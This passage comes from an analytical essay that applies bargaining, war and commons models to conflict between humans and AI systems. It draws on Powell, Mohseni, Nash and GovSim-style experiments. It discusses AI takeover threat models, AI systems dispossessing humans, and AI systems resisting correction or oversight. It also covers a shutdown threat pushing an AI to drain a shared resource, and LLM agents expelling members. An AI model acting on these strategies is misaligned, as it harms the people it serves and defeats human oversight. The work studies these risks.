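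This argument must also show how much an improvement on a test raises the chance of winning a war, because the two need not rise equally. An AI system that suddenly became better at mathematics might still depend on the same exposed power lines. In Powell's model, the relevant comparison is between the change in what the system could take by force and the surplus from peace.

Goldstein's remaining concern is how far a war would escalate. He treats limiting a war as an assurance game, in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often settle on limits that are obvious to both, such as a shoreline or a ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein calls these focal points and fears that many would be missing in a war between humans and AI. An AI system may have no civilians or cities that we could spare in exchange for it sparing ours,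 and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Some limits may still be possible. For example, a town that needs its hospital and an AI system that needs its data centre could agree to spare both.

Goldstein's proposed remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, war games, and AI systems that analyse evidence as people do. He would limit the growth of AI capabilities and prevent AI systems from improving AI. He suggests creating focal points by separating civilian from military systems or even giving AI its own territory, perhaps Antarctica. He also favours trade and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions.

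Some of these remedies could work against each other. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think very differently from one another, so that they have trouble cooperating against humans. If they also think differently from humans, the two sides may find it harder to agree on who would be likely to win a fight. A secure territory might make AI systems harder to defeat and so cause the power shift that worries him.

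Better tests could also reveal a reason to fight. According to Powell, British leaders became more willing to go to war in 1939 as they learned more about Hitler's aims, because they realised they were unwilling to satisfy him. In the example with rising power, the town learns from an accurate forecast that the AI system's chance of winning will reach 0.8. Better tests would therefore prevent wars that result from misjudging the odds, but they would do little when everyone can foresee that a promise will be broken.

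*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin landed heads. Goldstein's argument can support the claim that humans and AI have more ways to fail at bargaining than two human states do, but it cannot provide a probability of war.

He also does not apply it to AI systems vastly stronger than humanity. He compares such a conflict to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses so little by fighting that it has hardly any reason to bargain. In Fearon's model, a range of deals still exists as long as fighting causes some loss, but that range can shrink to almost nothing, like the 2 units left to the town in the earlier example.

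### When humans would halt the transition

Humans who fear a growing AI system may be able to stop its development without fighting a war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this choice in two periods. Humans and the AI system first agree on how to divide resources. Humans can then halt the transition to a more capable and independent system and keep the existing terms, or let the transition continue and accept a new agreement later.

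Humans halt if they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off than the first one. They have more reason to halt when the later system can produce more without humans, when humans would lose more if bargaining failed, or when the system has more bargaining power for other reasons, such as patience or speed. A halt can be bad for both sides, because a more capable system might produce enough to give both more than the first agreement did. If the AI system could commit in the first period to how output would be divided in the second, humans would halt only when no later division was better for both.

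An AI system is aligned to the degree that its own payoff includes the human payoff, and enough alignment can replace a commitment. In one numerical example, Mohseni tests 1,681 combinations of the later system's independence and bargaining power and counts those in which humans halt even though both sides could have done better by continuing.

| Alignment (0 = none, 1 = complete) | Combinations with a wasteful halt |
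|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

Wasteful halts are more common with a moderately aligned system than with an unaligned one. An alignment of 0.8 is enough for the system to give humans all the resources in the first period, so they have a great deal to lose, but not enough for it to treat them as well once it is much more capable.

The percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose for the example and are not probabilities of a real halt. The alignment scale also depends on how the model measures the two payoffs, so 0.998 is not a target engineers could test. Humans in the model can always halt development without penalty. If the AI system could resist, the decision to halt would be closer to the town's decision to attack.

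### Promises that humans could check

In both Powell's and Mohseni's models, the AI system gains by making its promises believable. When its chance of winning was about to rise from 0.4 to 0.8, it could expect 150 if the town attacked, but as much as 170 if it made a believable promise.

The town could accept the AI system's promise without being certain that the system would keep it. Suppose the system promises the town a total of 240 over both periods, and the town would still get 170 if the system later broke its word. Fighting would get the town 230, so accepting is better on average if the town is at least 86% sure that the system will keep its promise.

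An AI system might be able to provide stronger evidence than a government can. Its developers can test copies of it in thousands of situations, including ones in which breaking a promise would benefit it, and they may be able to build a limit into the system itself. Nobody can test a future president like this. But Goldstein's points about unexplained plans and unexpected behaviour apply to these tests too. A later version could also replace the system that passed the tests, and that untested version would then have to keep the promise.

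Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition. A device built later would reflect the AI system's greater bargaining power and might have to bind a system clever enough to escape it. Courts could enforce a promise, but only while the AI system had reason to obey them. If another AI system enforced it, humans would have to trust that system instead. Mohseni counts a limit inside the system itself as a form of alignment, so checking the promise would mean checking part of the system's alignment. Neither Mohseni nor Goldstein describes a device that already solves these problems.

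A promise about power may be easier to verify than one about intentions. Suppose the AI system agrees to limits on its chips and electricity that keep its later chance of winning at 0.55 instead of 0.8. It could then expect only 155 from a fight next period, so it could credibly offer the town up to 245 in total. The town would accept anything above 230, which leaves the AI system with between 155 and 170. The AI system would therefore gain by accepting the limits, since it could expect only 150 if the town attacked. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, although better software could still make the system more dangerous without using more of either.

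Being able to make binding commitments can also make war more likely, because a side can commit to threats, as in Clifton's commitment races. Baliga and Sjöström discuss a similar model in which the only equilibrium includes some risk of war if a side loses little enough by attempting a commitment. An AI system that could prove it would never break a peace agreement might be equally able to prove that it would fight unless it received 90 units.

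## Working out what a peaceful bargain leaves the weaker side

Two sides that avoid a fight still have to choose one of the deals that both prefer to fighting, and the weaker side may do much better under some of these deals than others. Economists usually predict the choice with a method from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). The method reduces a negotiation to the payoffs that the sides could reach by agreeing and the payoffs they get if bargaining fails, called the disagreement point.

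### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point:

(town's payoff − town's disagreement payoff) × (AI system's payoff − AI system's disagreement payoff).

Suppose the winner of a fight would take all 100 units of electricity, the AI system would win with a probability of 0.8, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. Without a deal, the AI system can expect 70 units and the town 10. If a deal gives the town 15 units, the town gains 5 and the AI system gains 15, so the product of their gains is 75. The product is largest, at 100, when the town gets 20 units and the AI system gets 80. When both sides value every unit equally, as they do here, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

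Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions. The deal must be Pareto-efficient, and two sides in identical positions must get the same payoff. The deal must also stay the same when options the sides would not have chosen are removed, and when either side's payoffs are rescaled. The last condition avoids the difficulty with Kalai and Kalai's method, which adds one side's payoffs to the other's. Doubling all the AI system's payoffs doubles every product, so the same deal still has the largest product.

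A side that is averse to risk does worse under this rule. If neither side gets anything without a deal and each values every unit equally, they split the electricity 50-50. But if the town's payoff is 10 times the square root of its units, the product of the two payoffs is largest when the town gets only 33.3 units. The town values its first units so highly that it will give up many others to avoid ending with none.

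The weighted form of the solution, which the economist Ehud Kalai published in 1977, allows for unequal bargaining power. It maximises

(town's gain)^(1 − *p*) × (AI system's gain)^*p*,

where *p* is the AI system's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. It covers advantages such as patience or speed that do not affect the disagreement point. In the example, the town gets 10 + 20(1 − *p*) units, which is 14 if *p* is 0.8. Even with all the bargaining power on its side, the town would get only 30, because the AI system would rather fight than accept less than 70. No value of *p* gives the town its no-interaction baseline of 40 units. The solution guarantees each side its disagreement payoff, and nothing in the formula refers to what the town would have had without the AI system.

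Esteban and Sakovics describe the disagreement point as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction that follows a failure to agree, so it depends on what each side could do to the other. Suppose the AI system finds a way to double the town's losses in a fight without losing anything more itself. The town's disagreement payoff falls from 10 to 0, and a deal between sides with equal bargaining power now gives it 15 units instead of 20. The AI system gains 5 units from a threat it never carries out. If the town could instead secure its original 40 units against attack, it would get at least 40 in any deal it accepted.

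In *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) let the result depend on the status quo as well as the threat point. Existing holdings therefore affect the result, but the theory gives a class of solutions instead of one simple formula. Applying it to the town would also require explaining why a much stronger opponent would give any weight to what the town already had.

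### What an uncaring AI will pay for human help

Mohseni, whose model of halting the transition appeared in the previous section, uses Nash's weighted solution to compare a peaceful bargain with the world before AI. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get the share *x*. Their payoff is

human payoff = 1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, *s* is 10 and humans need only 10% of the resources to be as well off as before. A much smaller share is therefore not necessarily dispossession.

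The AI's capability, κ, is the amount of its goal it can achieve with one unit of resources. If humans get at least the share that sustains their labour and institutions, the AI is fully productive and its output is κ(1 − *x*). Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of that, where θ is its independence. The AI's payoff combines its own goal with the human payoff:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × goal output + α × human payoff,

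where α is its alignment.

Consider an uncaring AI, with α = 0. If it works with humans, it produces κ(1 − *x*). If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κθ. It prefers to work with humans only if

κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, which means *x* < 1 − θ.

An AI that is 95% independent will therefore give humans at most 5% of the resources, half of what they need. The human payoff would be about 0.39, or 62% of what it was before AI. The capability κ cancels out of the inequality because a more capable AI produces more both with and without human help.

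The more an AI depends on humans, the more room there is for a deal that is good for them, but such a deal isn't guaranteed. An AI that is 50% independent would still gain from a deal that gave humans almost half the resources, which would leave them far better off than before AI. But if it had nearly all the bargaining power, it would give them only enough to keep them working and get them to accept. If humans needed 5% of the resources to keep working, and would lose half their earlier payoff if bargaining failed, they would again get only 5%. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides above their baselines without any alignment, but the sides agreed on such a division in only 37%. Like the figures for wasteful halts, these percentages are not probabilities.

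Humans can also gain leverage from their ability to do harm. If failing to agree would reduce the AI's output by a fraction γ of its maximum, the largest share it will give humans rises to 1 − θ + γ. With θ at 0.95 and γ at 0.1, the limit is 15%, which is more than humans need. But this leverage lasts only if the harm humans can do grows as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose humans can destroy a fixed amount of output, equal to 10% of the AI's current maximum. Once the AI is ten times as capable, the same damage is 1% of its maximum, and the limit falls to 6%.

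Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as those between cells and their mitochondria or between humans and domesticated animals, and one might raise these as an objection. Mohseni replies that they last because the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work.

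### How much alignment would make up for lost leverage

Now suppose the AI is fully independent and humans cannot harm it. Leaving them the share *x*ₕ that they need to reach their baseline costs the AI κ*x*ₕ of its goal output, which it weights by 1 − α. In return, human welfare rises from nothing to the baseline payoff *b*, which the AI weights by α. For the AI to be better off than without humans, it needs

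α*b* > (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ, or α > κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*).

With *x*ₕ at 0.1 and *b* at 0.63, the formula gives the following minimum values.

| AI capability (κ) | Minimum alignment (α) | Weight on the human payoff compared with the AI's own goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.16 times |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 0.94 | 16 times |
| 1000 | 0.99 | 158 times |

Between the last two rows, alignment rises by only 0.05, but the AI has to care ten times as much about humans relative to its own goal. The minimum alignment holds for any bargaining rule, but an AI with all the bargaining power needs more than the minimum because it chooses the division it likes best. At a capability of 10, for example, it needs an alignment of 0.73 instead of 0.61.

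The minimum alignment required stops rising if human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. When both are 10, humans need a tenth of the resources and the minimum is 0.61. It is still 0.61 when both are 1000, because humans then need only a thousandth of the resources, and the AI gives up no more output than before by leaving them that share. But Mohseni points out that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point.

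These values depend on the units of the two payoffs, as does the alignment of 0.998 needed to rule out wasteful halts. Suppose the AI with a capability of 1000 computes digits of pi, and we count its output in thousands of digits instead of single ones. Its capability is now 1 and the minimum alignment drops from 0.99 to 0.14, although the AI would make the same choices. Whatever units we choose, as long as we keep them fixed, the minimum alignment still approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable, provided that human needs don't shrink at the same rate.

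The trend also depends on the AI's goal being open-ended, so that a more capable AI has more use for each extra unit of resources. In the same set of calculations, Mohseni looked at cases where the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the human losses from failed bargaining were all high. The median alignment required was 0.98 for AIs with open-ended goals and 0.51 for the others. The choice of Nash's solution seems to matter much less. For AIs that were more than 80% independent and had open-ended goals, the median was between 0.96 and 0.98 under Nash's solution and two alternatives.

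The AI may also care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as the ratings people give it. In Mohseni's model, an AI with an alignment of 0.95 whose measure of human welfare is only half accurate acts like one with an alignment of 0.90. At a capability of 100, an alignment of 0.90 is too low to keep humans at their baseline.

### Comparative advantage and wages

Many economists would doubt that human help could become almost worthless. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that producers should do the work for which they give up the least valuable alternative. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by seeing a patient,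 or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 by seeing the patient for an hour. Using the computing power for the appointment would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the human doctor should see the patient.

This argument still holds if computing becomes more abundant, because people must still choose where to use it. But the argument depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to humans. Like Salib and Goldstein, Smith distinguishes computing, which only AI needs, from energy, which humans need too. If energy were all it took to make more AI, the owners of AI might bid up energy prices until other people could not afford food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land and human care they needed became more valuable in other uses. Smith expects governments to prevent the same thing from happening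 to people, and he thinks bottlenecks in making chips may keep computing scarce anyway. Two years later, he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* with a new introduction, in which he says one can read the essay as a case for limiting the energy and land that data centres use.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something to what AI produces. To stay above their baseline, they must add more than the share they need. The AI that is 95% independent gains from human help, but it gains less than the 10% of resources that humans would need to stay as well off as before. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly argues that the principle doesn't ensure that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay enough to live on.

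Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models wages in a world where AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. A worker's wage then converges to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, because no employer has a reason to pay more. Suppose a resident of the town earns $200 a day inspecting power lines, and the AI system becomes able to do a day's inspections with $15 of computing. The inspector can now earn at most $15 a day for this work. If food and rent cost $60 a day and no other job pays better, the inspector cannot live on the wage. Comparative advantage still applies, since hiring the inspector frees $15 of computing for other uses.

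According to Restrepo, this could not happen to workers as a whole if computing and human skill were the only scarce inputs. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so total wages could not fall below their earlier level. Some inspectors might be ruined, but other workers would gain at least as much as those inspectors lost. But workers also need land and electricity to produce what they did before, and data centres may have outbid them for both. Wages could then fall below subsistence for workers in general.

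Restrepo considers this risk limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of energy. He also notes that people own the land and other scarce inputs, so they would receive the higher prices AI paid for these. Their combined income from wages and scarce inputs would still be higher than before. This should reassure residents who own land or shares in a power station and can hold on to them, but it does little for those who have only their labour to sell.

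Labour's share of total income also falls towards zero in the model, but that alone does not mean workers lose what they have. Suppose the work of everyone in the economy is worth 10 units of computing, and computers supply another 90. Wages are then 10% of income. If computers later supply 9,990 units, wages fall to 0.1% of income, even if every worker can buy as much as before.

Korinek and Suh (2024) are less optimistic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide human work into small tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines master the simplest first. Automation lowers wages by making labour less scarce, while investment in machines raises them by making it scarcer. Wages may rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex to automate, but they collapse if machines can do everything. They may fall even before then if automation outpaces investment, and a fixed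 supply of resources such as minerals can make the decline worse. Wages could still keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they measure wages from different starting points. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that uses no computing. Korinek and Suh measure the fall in wages from a time when machines had already made workers more productive at tasks that nobody could yet automate. In their basic model, the wage after full automation is exactly what workers would earn without machines. The wage could therefore satisfy Restrepo's guarantee and still be far below what people earned just before the last tasks were automated.

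### Whether humans are cheap to keep

An AI might leave humans enough simply because they need so little. It might also be deterred from taking more. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that most unaligned AIs would have no compelling reason to harm humans. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make more by trading within the law, because someone might shut it down if it stole or used violence. Leverage can protect people in this way, but only if the AI has something to fear from them.

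Mohseni credits Barnett with a further objection, that humans who care only about consumption need few resources to satisfy them and an AI with a bounded goal would have little reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this, but not for AIs with open-ended goals. If human productivity rose a thousandfold, humans would need only 0.1% of the resources to be as well off as before AI. An independent AI that didn't care about them could still use that 0.1% for its own goal. With growth, the AI can be less aligned and still leave humans as well off, but growth doesn't give an uncaring AI a reason to share.

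People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and this is not cheap for an AI that wants to keep its goal. In an extension of the model, the human payoff gives a weight *c* to control, and humans use full control to correct the AI with probability ρ. No gain in consumption can make up for losing all control. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and could otherwise achieve its bounded goal completely, humans stay above their baseline only if

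α ≥ ρ / (ρ + *c*).

The more effective human oversight is, the more the AI must care about humans to accept it. If control and consumption matter equally (*c* = 0.5), the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept a 10% chance of correction, and at least 0.5 to accept a 50% chance.

An AI that doesn't need humans might also leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans keep their baseline if the AI can get everything it wants without taking what they have. This was true when the AI system's task needed only 60 of the region's 100 units. But an AI system with an open-ended goal would want the town's electricity too, and it might get it without violence, by offering the power stations' owners more than the residents could afford.

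A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that if AIs could take everything by force, a deal to avoid war would amount to extortion. The terms would get worse for humans as they had less to offer and war became less risky for the AIs, until the AIs offered only a painless death in return for not resisting. Even that deal would be a Pareto improvement over a painful defeat.

### Who can be undercut

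If several AIs wanted human partners, competition among them would raise the human share, but only up to a limit. In Mohseni's model, an AI that wins the partnership produces κ(1 − *x*), where *x* is the human share, and one that loses produces κθ, where θ is its independence from humans. Bidding therefore stops when humans get 1 − θ. If the bidders are all 95% independent, humans get 5%, and adding more such bidders doesn't raise that share. Copies of a single AI might bargain as one party instead of bidding against each other.

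Another problem arises if several AIs care about humans. When one of them gives something to humans, the others benefit too, so each would rather another AI did the giving.

Competition among humans lowers their share, even when the AI system depends on human work. Suppose the AI system needs a crew to maintain its machines, and the crew's work is worth 40 units of electricity to it. The town's northern and southern districts each have a suitable crew, so the AI system does not depend on either district in particular. Without a deal, each district would have 12 units, compared with its baseline of 20. If the north asks for 30 units in return for the work, the south can offer to do it for 29, the north can reply with 28, and so on. If a district gives up nothing by doing the work, the amount falls to almost zero and both districts are left with about 12 units.

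If the town council negotiated for both districts and had the same bargaining power as the AI system, the two sides would split the 40 units equally. The town would get 20 on top of the 24 it would have without a deal, and its total of 44 would be slightly above its baseline. However, the council would have to stop either district from making a separate deal, and it would lose its leverage if a crew from another region could do the work. Mohseni proves that, in general, groups offering the same input each get only their disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on that input. Human wages fall to the cost of computing for much the same reason, except that the worker's competitor is a machine.

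Chips and data centres give leverage to the few people who control them, not to humanity as a whole, though such concentrated control might make the leverage seem more secure. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what an AI with a capability of 100 depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI is 92% independent. The rest of the population already needs an alignment of 0.81 to do so when the AI is 50% independent, and 0.96 when it is 90% independent. Mohseni assumes that the rest have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more if bargaining failed. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no alignment at 50% independence.

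## Modelling a shared resource that can be used up

The region's power stations supply 100 units of electricity no matter how the town and the AI system divide them, but many other resources yield less the more heavily they are used. Suppose both sides also pump water from the same aquifer, the town for its households and the AI system to cool its data centre. Pumping lowers the water table, so each litre costs more to lift. Either side can therefore harm the other without attacking it, by pumping more for itself.

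### Why separate users take too much

Let a unit of water be worth 1 to whoever pumps it, and let the cost of lifting it be *X*, the total that all users pump. A user that pumps *x* then earns

*x*(1 − *X*).

If one council controlled every pump, it would choose the total that makes *X*(1 − *X*) as large as possible. That total is 1/2, which yields 1/4. Users who decide separately pump more. A user that pumps slightly more earns 1 − *X* on each additional unit, but it also raises the cost of the *x* units it was already pumping. It stops where the two effects cancel, at *x* = 1 − *X*. The higher costs for everyone else don't enter its calculation. With *n* users in equilibrium,

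*X* = *n*(1 − *X*), which gives *X* = *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Users | Total use | Each user's payoff | Joint payoff | Share of the best joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.139 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 33% |

Economists call this pattern the tragedy of the commons. A commons is a resource that many people share and that is hard to keep anyone from using. The mathematics is older than the name. According to *A constraint-based framework to study rationality, competition and cooperation in fisheries* (2016), the economist Gordon's 1954 work on fisheries applied a theory of two competing firms that Cournot published in 1838. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) finds the same result in a more detailed model, which includes how a fish population spreads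 through an area: adding players can sharply reduce the total catch.

With two users, overuse wastes only 11% of what the aquifer could yield, but the town loses more than half of what it would earn alone. Its earnings fall from 0.25, its no-interaction baseline, to 0.111 when one AI system also pumps. Even the best agreement, which limits total pumping to 1/2 and splits it evenly, gives the town 0.125, half its baseline. The aquifer can't yield more than 0.25 in total, so anything the AI system earns from it leaves the town below its baseline. To avoid dispossessing the town, the AI system would have to compensate it with something else, such as cheap electricity.

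### Whether copies of an AI are one user or many

Suppose the town shares the aquifer with nine copies of the AI system. The town earns 0.111 if the copies count as one user and 0.008 if they count as nine, which makes ten users in total.

Whether the copies behave like one user or nine depends on what each is trying to achieve. Copies that all try to increase their combined payoff behave like one user, even if they decide separately, because each takes account of the harm it causes the others. If each copy tries to keep its own servers cool, they behave like nine users, even though they run the same software.

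The copies usually earn more by acting as one user, but not always. They earn a total of 0.111 as one user and 0.074 as nine. But as two users that ignore each other's payoffs, they earn 0.125, while the town's payoff drops to 0.063. The two together pump more than a single user would, and the town responds by pumping less. An AI system could therefore raise its own payoff and lower the town's by splitting itself into two independent parts.

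A copy might also reason that the other copies will do whatever it does, since they are identical, and so choose as if it were choosing for all of them. Copies that reasoned like this would limit their use of the resource even if each cared only about itself.

### When one side can extract more cheaply

So far, all users have had the same costs. Suppose instead that the town has to spend an additional *c* on every unit it pumps, perhaps for staff and repairs, while the AI system's automated pumps need neither. If the town pumps *x* and the AI system pumps *y*, their payoffs are

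town = *x*(1 − *x* − *y* − *c*)

AI system = *y*(1 − *x* − *y*).

When each side chooses its best reply to the other, the town pumps (1 − 2*c*)/3 and the AI system pumps (1 + *c*)/3.

| Town's additional cost (*c*) | Town pumps | AI system pumps | Town's payoff | AI system's payoff | Town's payoff if it were alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.028 | 0.174 | 0.141 |
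| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 |

Once *c* reaches 1/2, the town stops using the aquifer. The AI system pumps 1/2 on its own, so another unit of water is worth only 1/2 after the cost of lifting it, and the town would have to spend at least that much to get it. The AI system pumps exactly the amount that yields the most, so nothing is wasted, and nobody has fought or broken a promise, but the town has lost everything it used to earn there.

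More competitors with no additional costs would drive the town out sooner. Nine copies acting separately would pump a total of 0.9, so the town would stop pumping once *c* reached 0.1.

### The great fish war

Many shared resources renew themselves, so what users leave this year affects what they can take next year. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two users of a fish population who both take this into account. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, write the model out. If the stock is *S* and the users catch *h*₁ and *h*₂, then

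next year's stock = (*S* − *h*₁ − *h*₂)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. The units are such that an unfished stock settles at 1. Each user's payoff in a year is the logarithm of its catch, so the first fish matter most, and it discounts later payoffs by a factor δ per year.

A user weighs a slightly larger catch today against the smaller stocks it will face in later years. Write *a* for δ × α, and let *L* be the fraction of the stock that both users together leave in the water. The two considerations balance when the user's own catch, as a fraction of the stock, is

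((1 − *a*)/*a*) × *L*.

The fractions that the users catch and the fraction they leave, *L*, must add up to 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and both users have a discount factor of 0.8, so that *a* is 0.4 and each takes 1.5 times what is left. If the two users compete, *L* + 1.5*L* + 1.5*L* = 1, so they leave 25% of the stock. If they cooperate, they act like a single owner, so *L* + 1.5*L* = 1 and they leave 40%. In general, cooperating users leave a fraction *a* of the stock, and two competing users leave *a*/(2 − *a*). Ten competing users with the same discount factor would leave about 6%.

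The next table also includes a less patient user, whose discount factor is 0.4. That user takes four times what is left.

| Two users | Fraction left | Fraction each takes | Stock in the long run | Yearly catch in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating, equally patient | 40% | 30%, 30% | 0.40 | 0.120, 0.120 |
| Competing, equally patient | 25% | 37.5%, 37.5% | 0.25 | 0.094, 0.094 |
| Competing, the latter less patient | 15% | 23%, 62% | 0.15 | 0.036, 0.095 |

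Competing users take a larger fraction of a smaller stock, and in the long run each catches 22% less than if they had cooperated. A user with the stock to itself would catch 0.24 a year, so even when users cooperate, each catches half its baseline.

When one user is less patient than the other, the patient user is hurt most. The impatient user catches far more at first, but the stock shrinks until that user's yearly catch is almost the same as if it had been patient. The patient user's catch falls by more than 60%.

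The threat of shutdown could make an AI system impatient in this way. As in Saklakov's comparison of work and takeover, a system that may not exist next year gives next year less weight. If its discount factor is 0.8 and it faces a 50% risk of shutdown each year, its effective discount factor is 0.4. A town that threatened shutdown to protect itself would therefore give the system a reason to drain the resource while it still could. A system that expected to run for centuries might be more patient than the town, in which case the town would take the larger share.

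The fish in this model never quite run out, because each player's payoff is the logarithm of its catch, which makes a catch of zero infinitely bad. A real stock may collapse once it falls below some minimum, in which case the model understates the damage competition can do.

Amir and Nannerup also show that overfishing in this model depends on each user's ability to react to the stock. If the town leaves more fish, next year's stock is larger and the AI system takes its usual fraction of the increase, so the town has less reason to save. If both users instead commit at the start to a fixed catch for every future year, whatever the town saves remains available to it, and the two users leave as many fish as they would if they were cooperating.

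Regulators could therefore make users submit binding plans. Amir and Nannerup argue that this would need less policing than ordinary quotas, because a user whose rivals keep to their plans gains nothing by breaking its own. This holds only if users affect one another solely through the stock, and not, for example, by selling in the same market. Users might also want to revise their plans later, so someone has to enforce the original plans.

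### Hardin and Ostrom

The biologist Garrett Hardin named the tragedy of the commons in a 1968 article that remains the best-known account of how users can ruin a resource they share. His argument applies to what economists call open access, where nobody owns or regulates the resource and each user takes more whenever they benefit from doing so. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that ruin is not inevitable. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence, collected by Ostrom and others, that communities have preserved shared resources by monitoring use and imposing penalties that grow with repeated offences. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) credits this research with showing that groups can write their own rules for many kinds of commons.

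Hardin and Ostrom disagree more about what users can do than about their incentives. In the aquifer model, users can only choose how much to pump. In the communities Ostrom studied, users can also talk to, watch and punish one another. The successful cases she documented show that such communities exist, but we can't use them to estimate how often a community will succeed.

It is also unclear whether an AI system could be a member of such a community. Monitoring might be easier than among fishermen, because a meter can record every litre a data centre pumps. It is less clear that penalties would work, because a highly independent system may have little that the town can take away.

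### Language models sharing a resource

Researchers have tested whether AI agents run by language models, the systems behind chatbots, can preserve a shared resource. The best-known test is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reuses the game and lists its rules. A pool holds up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately names an amount to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds. If the pool starts full, the agents can take a total of 50 units every round without shrinking it.

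Most groups in Piatti and colleagues' tests failed to preserve the resource, even though they could discuss their plans between rounds. GovSim can also give each agent a hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as that agent planned to take. *Theory of Scene* omits the hint because a good coordination method should produce this reasoning without help.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues asked when overuse begins. In their experiment, four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) share an electricity reserve. To keep its own supply going, each copy needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours from the reserve every night after using its surplus from the day, so the four need 11 in total. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. The experimenters varied only the speed of refilling, setting the most the reserve could regain in a round at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17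 kilowatt-hours. They ran each model ten times in each condition, with 24 rounds per run.

All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace all 11 kilowatt-hours, but drew it down too far when it could not. Compared with the level at which it refills fastest, the reserve in the scarcest condition was on average 39% lower with GPT-5.4-mini, 46% lower with Gemini and 58% lower with Grok. As a result, the copies themselves later had to buy more backup power from the utility grid. Evidently, running copies of the same model was not enough to make them act as one user.

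Even under scarcity, the agents could have avoided this result by switching off some of their demand or putting more of their own surplus into the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested users would do under the same rules. In every condition, users with a discount factor of 0.95 kept the reserve at or above the level at which it refills fastest. Less patient users, with a discount factor of 0.90, depleted it under scarcity about as badly as Grok did, so the models behaved like impatient users.

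This doesn't necessarily mean they reasoned badly. The experimenters didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be, and an agent that thinks a run may end soon has a reason to be impatient. The agents also couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, so they had none of the means that Ostrom's communities use to manage shared resources.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives agents some of those means. Five agents share a fishery, write their own rules, and can fine a member for taking too much, move resources between members or expel someone. Depending on the setting, the catch is enough for all five, only just enough, or too small to support everyone. Some agents sacrificed others or themselves, while expressing ethical concerns. Their readiness to do so depended on how scarce fish were and on a single sentence in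 their instructions. They were much less willing to expel members when the group had savings. Self-government among AI agents can therefore include deciding who has to go without, which would give a small minority of humans in such a group reason to worry.

### When one agent has more power

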